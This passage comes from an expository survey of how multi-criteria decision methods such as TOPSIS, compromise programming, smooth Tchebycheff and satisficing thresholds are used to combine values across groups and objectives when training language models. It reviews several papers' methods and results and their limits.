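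Once the residents had formed eight groups, the researchers used TOPSIS to rank the six energy policies for each group. Making the area a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another. A different method had already combined the residents' views, and the researchers used TOPSIS in the ordinary way, to rank options, with values as the criteria. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by A. López-García that uses TOPSIS to reach the agreed value systems themselves.

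### Learning values from choices

All these methods need a complete value system for each person, and few people could write theirs down. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead learn value systems from people's choices. They used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. They assumed that travellers cared about speed, cost and comfort, and that everyone meant the same thing by these values but weighted them differently. Their method sorts travellers into groups and learns a set of weights for each group.

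A single set of weights matched 80.7% of travellers' choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 people cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about speed and 38 mostly about cost. Business trips made up 23% of the speed group, compared with 9% overall, and shopping trips were twice as common in the cost group as overall. The method had no data on trip purpose, so this suggests that the groups reflect real differences.

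The gain of about four percentage points is modest, though, and the learned values may not match their labels. The single set of weights put 99% on comfort. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, and had left the model to learn which route was more comfortable in the 28% of cases where these conflicted. They suspect this allowed the model to fit choices that had little to do with comfort. An ordinary reward model without named values agreed with 96% of the choices, but its scores didn't correspond to speed, cost or comfort. So a developer who wants values she can name and combine may have to accept less accurate predictions of people's choices.

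The assumption that everyone means the same thing by a value also rules out disagreements like the one about guns. That assumption is reasonable for train fares, but much less so for security or respect.

### One consensus or several?

The case for several agreements is strongest when people fall into separate camps. With equal weights and p = 2, the European consensus on same-sex parenting among religious people is −0.22. Of the 34 countries, only Hungary, Italy and Slovenia are within 0.1 of that value. A system built on this consensus would give most countries a view that is neither their own nor their neighbours'. The decentralized method also lets someone who rejects every agreement keep their own value system, which a single consensus does not allow.

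But some decisions apply to everyone. The researchers suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas, which would work if the groups lived apart. If it must adopt one energy plan, it still has to reconcile the eight groups' rankings, with each group as a column in a new decision matrix. Weighting the groups equally would give a resident who agreed with nobody as much influence as a group of hundreds. Weighting them by size avoids this, but again raises the question of how to protect small groups.

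An AI assistant can adopt several agreements more easily than a municipality can, because it can answer different users differently. But different answers don't work for a rule about whether the assistant helps people surveil their neighbours, because the answer also affects the neighbours, who may belong to another group.

For decisions like that, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that people with opposed views may need to talk before anyone combines their answers. A citizens' panel can uncover arguments that a survey misses, and even an unfinished discussion can help people agree on what the dispute is about. However, panels are slow, two panels can reach different conclusions from the same starting point, and discussion sometimes pushes people further apart. A developer could also combine the two approaches by using the groups found in a survey to choose the panel's members, so that even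 the smallest group is represented.

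## Where have ideal points and targets been used to train language models?

Some researchers have used ideal points and targets to train language models, whereas the European and Dutch studies combined people's values without changing how any AI system behaves. In nearly all of this training work, each column of the decision matrix is a quality of a response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and a separate reward model scores it. The arithmetic would be the same if each column were a group of people, but much of the evidence might not apply.

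Most of these methods still train on a weighted sum of rewards. They use the ideal point or target to set the weights and adjust them throughout training.

### A set of acceptable rewards

The method closest to compromise programming comes from Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*. They combine the rewards r₁ to rₘ for m qualities with the formula

combined reward = (α₁r₁^p + α₂r₂^p + … + αₘrₘ^p)^(1/p), with p no higher than 1,

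where the weights α add up to 1. This p works in the opposite direction from the one in compromise programming, because it applies to rewards instead of regrets. The formula is a weighted average when p = 1, and low rewards count for more as p falls. With equal weights, rewards of 4 and 1 combine to 2.5 at p = 1, to 2.25 at p = 0.5, and to 1 at p = minus infinity, where only the lowest reward counts.

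The developer then chooses a level c. The target set contains every list of rewards that combines to at least c. Training looks for the policy whose expected rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, are closest to this set in straight-line distance. As in goal programming, exceeding the target brings no further benefit, so if c is easy to reach, many policies tie at a distance of zero. If c is the highest level any policy can reach, the closest policy is also the one with the highest combined reward.

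Xiong and Singh turn this into a series of weighted sums because weighted sums have a convenient shortcut. Suppose the developer has already trained one model for each quality. The best policy for a weighted sum then gives each response a probability proportional to the product of those models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The developer can therefore change the weights without any new training. There is no such formula when p is below 1, so the method repeats four steps:

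1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Average the expected rewards of all the policies found so far.
3. Project this average onto the target set, which means finding the nearest point in the set.
4. Use the gaps between the average and that point as the next weights.

The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds. For example, suppose the rewards are the three groups' scores for the responses to the grieving user, the target is at least 7 from every group, and there is no penalty for drifting:

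| Round | Weights | Best response | Average scores so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A | 10, 9, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 6 | C | 6, 6, 5.5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1.5 | B | 6, 6, 5.67 |

After round 1, only group 3 is below 7, so it gets all the weight in round 2. With more rounds, the mixture approaches 96% B and 4% A, which is 1.71 from the target, compared with 1.73 for B alone. A and B have equal weighted sums at the weights the method converges to, so a single weighted sum couldn't have determined this mixture.

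### What the theory guarantees

The procedure goes back to a 1956 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about repeated games in which the payoff of each round is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under certain conditions a player can steer the average payoff into a target set whatever the opponent does. After T rounds, the remaining distance is at most proportional to 1/√T.

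One condition is that the target set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Xiong and Singh's sets are convex because p is at most 1, but some reasonable target sets are not convex. For example, a user might accept a fully secular reply or a fully religious one but dislike a blend. Extending the theory to such sets is an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that the player finds an exact best response in every round. Paxton points out that training a neural network finds only an approximate one, using learned estimates of value, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. Paxton adds that widely deployed RLHF systems don't work this way.

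Xiong and Singh prove guarantees for learned rewards, assuming that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the data cover those features well enough, the gap to the best achievable distance shrinks with the square root of both the number of comparisons and the number of rounds. They call the assumption purely theoretical, and the version they tested doesn't use it.

### Groups with different priorities

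Xiong and Singh also extend the method to several groups of people. Each group has its own weights, p and level c, and therefore its own target set. All groups share the same reward models, so they may disagree about how much helpfulness matters but not about how helpful a response is. The developer can estimate a group's weights by asking its members which quality differs most between two responses, since they should more often name the qualities they care about.

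There are two ways to reconcile the groups. The "consensus" version minimizes the distance to the region where all the target sets overlap. Such a region always exists, because high enough rewards satisfy everyone, but it may be out of reach. The other version minimizes what Xiong and Singh call "malfare":

malfare = [ζ₁(d₁²)^q + ζ₂(d₂²)^q + … + ζₙ(dₙ²)^q]^(1/q)

Here d₁ is the distance from the first group's target set, ζ₁ is that group's weight, and q is at least 1. This is compromise programming with people as the criteria. It uses squared distances from targets instead of regrets and keeps the weights outside the power. Raising q protects the group furthest from its target more, but weakens the guarantee. Halving the part of the error bound that depends on the number of rounds takes 4 times as many rounds at q = 1 and 64 times as many at q = 3.

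The groups share reward models, so their distances have a common unit, but the distances don't measure how dissatisfied people are. When a group's p is 1, its distance is its shortfall in weighted reward divided by √(α₁² + … + αₘ²). A shortfall of one point is a distance of 1.41 for a group that weights two qualities 0.5 each, and 1.10 for a group that weights them 0.9 and 0.1. So the first group has more influence because its priorities are more even.

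### How well projection worked

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated the rewards from 100 prompts. The table shows the distance from the target (lower is better) for harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Projection | Weighted-sum shortcut | Averaging the models' parameters | Training on the combined reward |
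|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

Projection scored best in every row, but the score is the distance it was designed to minimize, while the methods in the next two columns maximized a weighted sum. The last column is a fairer comparison, because that method also aimed at the non-linear combination. It may have failed because its formula can't handle negative rewards. The researchers replaced those rewards with zero, which leaves training with no signal about how to improve them.

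For harmlessness and humour, projection did best in four of five rows, though in two of them it beat the weighted-sum shortcut by only 0.002 and 0.003. The researchers also compared projection, with p set to minus infinity, with MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward. Projection's lowest reward was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146).

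The test with two groups used the consensus version, and its "groups" were two settings of the formula instead of real people. Projection came closer to the target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in three of five cases for harmlessness and humour, and in four of five for harmlessness and helpfulness. But the harmlessness and helpfulness cases left nothing to reconcile, because one group's target required only that neither reward be negative, and the other's already required that. The distances are therefore almost the same as in the first column of the table. The harmlessness and humour cases combined two different targets, but both still favoured more of each quality. The grieving user's groups are harder to reconcile because a more religious reply pleases one and displeases the others.

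### Smoothing the largest regret

Compromise programming with p = infinity is awkward for training because only the objective with the largest regret affects each update. When a different objective takes its place, the direction of training changes abruptly. Smooth Tchebycheff methods replace the maximum with a formula that gives every objective some influence. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use this version to train robots:

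score = −μ × log[exp(w₁(z − r₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₘ(z − rₘ)/μ)]

The rewards r run from 0 to 1 after normalization, the weights w add up to 1, and z is the ideal value for every objective. When μ is close to 0, the score depends almost entirely on the largest weighted gap. When μ is large, the formula ranks options much as a weighted sum does. So μ works like p in compromise programming, but in reverse. With equal weights and the grieving user's normalized scores, response B wins if μ is below about 0.27, and A wins above that.

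Instead of estimating the ideal point z, Murillo-González and colleagues fix it at a constant above 1, which no normalized reward can reach. The choice of z matters only when the weights are unequal. A higher z then enlarges the gaps of heavily weighted objectives the most, so it acts like a further change in the weights.

They normalize each reward by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, so the scale can shift as training continues. Suppose an objective has ranged from 0 to 10 and the policy averages 5, for a normalized score of 0.5. If the robot then reaches an outcome worth −10, the same average becomes 0.75. Training then gives that objective less weight, although the robot has barely improved at it. The crude joke changed the ranking of responses to the grieving user in the same way. Here the effect can last, because one very bad early outcome continues to set the bottom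 of the scale.

In the main test, a robot had to find objects, limit its exposure and explore an area. The researchers measured hypervolume, the volume of score combinations that the results match or exceed. Their full system reached 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for the unsmoothed maximum. Most of this gain probably came from parts of the system other than the smooth Tchebycheff formula. When the researchers kept those parts and fixed μ at 10, which makes the formula nearly a weighted sum, hypervolume was still 0.262. Removing a step that resolves conflicts between the objectives' updates lowered hypervolume to 0.187. *GraphAllocBench* also found smooth Tchebycheff the most robust of the formulas it tried when the Pareto frontier had deep dents, but it didn't involve language models either.

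### Tchebycheff training on language models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested smooth Tchebycheff and eight other ways of combining objectives on language models. In the main experiment, models learned to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Training often improved clarity and conciseness while accuracy fell from its peak.

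On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, smooth Tchebycheff finished with an accuracy of 0.44. Lu and Jiang's method, which raises an objective's weight when training seems to be neglecting it, finished at 0.42, and a plain weighted sum averaged about 0.36. But the Tchebycheff responses were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's method, so the small lead in accuracy came with a large loss of conciseness. Accuracy also still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. On another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, smooth Tchebycheff improved all three objectives, while the weighted sum lost accuracy. Seven of the other methods also improved all three, so this result is only weak evidence for using an ideal point in particular.

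Lu and Jiang derive a rule for predicting which objectives will suffer. For a small training step, the change in an objective's average reward is roughly proportional to the covariance between that reward and the combined score. Training will therefore lower an objective if responses with a high combined score tend to do badly on it. The rule also applies when each objective is the score of a group of people. If a model gives the grieving user responses A, B and C equally often and training maximizes the groups' total score, the covariance is 6.7 for group 1 and −7.4 for group 3, so the first step makes group 3 worse off.

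A developer could monitor this covariance for every group, but that wouldn't catch every problem. In a test of instruction following, the covariance was negative for helpfulness on about 42% of prompts, and helpfulness did decline. In the mathematics test, accuracy fell from its peak even though the covariance was almost never negative. The rule predicts only the effect of the next training step.

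Some objectives are also much easier to satisfy than others. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news articles using a weighted sum of rewards, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 (a token is a word or part of one). They became more faithful to the articles but left out almost everything. If the rewards came from groups of people, training might similarly favour the group whose reward model is easiest to satisfy.

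### Specialists as an ideal point

A developer can estimate an ideal point by training a separate specialist model for each objective and recording the score it reaches. *APEX* (2026) does this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. It uses the ideal point only to help set weights. An objective's weight depends on how strongly it is currently driving training, how much it conflicts with the others, and how much it still needs to improve:

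need = 1 + max(0, (ideal score − current score) / ideal score)

This divides the regret by the ideal score instead of by the range from worst to best, so the result depends on where each scale has its zero. If the specialists' scores in the table below are the ideals, the original model's need is 1.36 for readable text and 1.08 for human preference.

| | Readable text | Human preference | Technical quality | Aesthetics |
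|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Text specialist | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Preference specialist | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX beat equal fixed weights on three objectives and did worse on the fourth, readable text. Its reported hypervolume was 4.49, about eleven times the 0.41 for fixed weights. The paper approximates hypervolume by multiplying the four rescaled improvements over the original model, so several moderate gains multiply into a very large one. The Nash solution maximizes the same product, with the original model as the disagreement point. The results come from single training runs, and it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the ideal point, since APEX also changes the normalization and uses two other signals to set the weights.

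Specialist models would also suit groups of people, and Chidambaram and colleagues' method already uses one for each type of annotator. However, more groups require more compute, and a specialist for a small group would have little data to learn from.

### A direction from the ideal

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, use an ideal point to choose training examples. They score a dataset of prompts and responses with reward models for qualities such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and take the highest score for each quality as the ideal. A user's priorities then define a compromise point:

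compromise point = lowest score + weight × (highest score − lowest score)

The method draws a line from the ideal through this point and fine-tunes the model on examples near the line. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2. The compromise point is (0.8, 0.2), and at every point on the line the shortfall in helpfulness is four times the shortfall in harmlessness. With two qualities, the line contains exactly the points where the weighted regrets are equal, which compromise programming with p = infinity is meant to reach. With three or more qualities, the two methods generally differ.

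Gu and colleagues prefer a direction to a weighted sum because a weighted sum can give the same score to examples with very different trade-offs. With equal weights, scores of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7) both average 0.6. The method first keeps only the Pareto-optimal examples, adding the next-best layers if there are too few, and then chooses those near the line. After fine-tuning, it generates new responses, selects the best in the same way, and trains again. Gu and colleagues report that it outperformed five other methods on two tasks.

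One weakness is that the selection compares responses to different prompts, so a good reply to a hard question may score lower than an ordinary reply to an easy one and be left out of the training data. The ideal point also comes from the most extreme scores in the dataset, so a few unusual examples can change which responses are selected.

The weights in this method describe one user's priorities, and the developer trains a separate model for each set of weights. This could help an assistant serve users with different priorities, but it doesn't reconcile those priorities.

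### Good enough on everything but one

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing while a model writes its answer. The method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward and requires the others to reach set thresholds. At each step, it estimates how possible next tokens would affect every reward and makes the more promising ones more likely. A reward with a threshold gets no weight if the answer is on course to meet it, and more weight if not. A user can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

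The researchers chose the threshold for harmlessness by comparing a reward model's scores with GPT-4's judgments. They generated responses with a language model, scored them with the reward model, and asked GPT-4 whether each one was harmless. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

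With this approach, SITAlign's responses beat those of the leading weighted-sum method by 22.3% in GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, while still meeting the harmlessness threshold. With a humour threshold instead, the improvement was about 10%. Both comparisons measured helpfulness, which SITAlign maximized while the other method balanced it against the second reward.

A developer could also calibrate thresholds this way for groups of people. They could ask members of each group which responses are acceptable, then set the group's threshold at the score above which members accept 90% of responses. The thresholds would then have a similar meaning across groups even if the groups' scores had no common unit, though a group could still be stricter than it needed to be.

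The method suits groups of people less well for two reasons. First, one reward must be primary, and it is hard to justify choosing a particular group's. Second, the thresholds apply to expected rewards. Suppose a developer maximizes group 1's score for the grieving user and requires at least 4 from the other groups. Without a penalty for drifting, the best policy gives response A 40% of the time and response B 60%. Group 3's average is then exactly 4, but it scores the response at 1 in 40% of conversations.

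*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses similar constraints during training and learns from pairwise comparisons on each objective. In a motivating two-objective example, it shows that models trained only on pairs where both objectives favour the same response miss large parts of the Pareto frontier. A developer who discards every pair on which annotators disagree could have the same problem, because the remaining data contain no information about trade-offs.

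### TOPSIS without the people

Machine learning researchers mostly use TOPSIS to choose between data, models or strategies. *DONOD* (2025) uses it to decide which examples to keep for fine-tuning a language model. It ranks the examples on two measures of how each one changes the model. One is meant to indicate better generalization, and the other to indicate noisy or harmful updates. TOPSIS still requires a choice of weights, even if they are equal, although *DONOD* presents the method as avoiding the subjective weights of a weighted sum.

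*Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) uses TOPSIS to choose a strategy for handling a model's errors. It gives performance a weight of 0.6, and generalizability and stability 0.2 each. The paper argues that closeness scores, unlike the original measurements, can be compared across datasets because they always run from 0 to 1. However, the ideal and anti-ideal points usually depend on the available options, so a score of 0.7 on one dataset may not mean the same as 0.7 on another.

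The ranking of text-embedding models with TOPSIS and VIKOR belongs to the same category, because its criteria were datasets. No published work seems to use either method to combine annotators' feedback when training a language model.

### From qualities to people

The mathematics and much of the engineering should carry over from qualities to people. Projection and the covariance rule work the same way whatever the rewards stand for. Xiong and Singh treat earlier work that gives each group its own reward model as a special case of training with several objectives. A developer could therefore use the columns for groups instead of qualities without changing the algorithm, though unstable updates and shifting scales would still be problems.

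The reported improvements are less likely to carry over to conflicts between people. These experiments used two to four rewards, and in most cases suitable training raised all of them above the original model's scores. With people, there may be dozens of groups, some of which want opposite things. A group can also exaggerate its scores to get a larger share of the training, a problem that doesn't arise with a reward for helpfulness.

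Reward models for single qualities, such as helpfulness, also leave out some of the disagreement that a compromise should address. A helpfulness model typically learns from many people's pooled judgments, so it averages over those who like long answers and those who like short ones. Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness afterwards can't recover that disagreement.

The researchers measured success with automatic scores or, in SITAlign's case, GPT-4's judgments. A higher minimum across several reward models is useful evidence that an algorithm works as intended, but it doesn't show that the people it serves worst are happier. To test that, a developer would need to train a reward model for each of several real groups, then train one language model with a weighted sum and another with a distance. New members of each group could rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote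 them.
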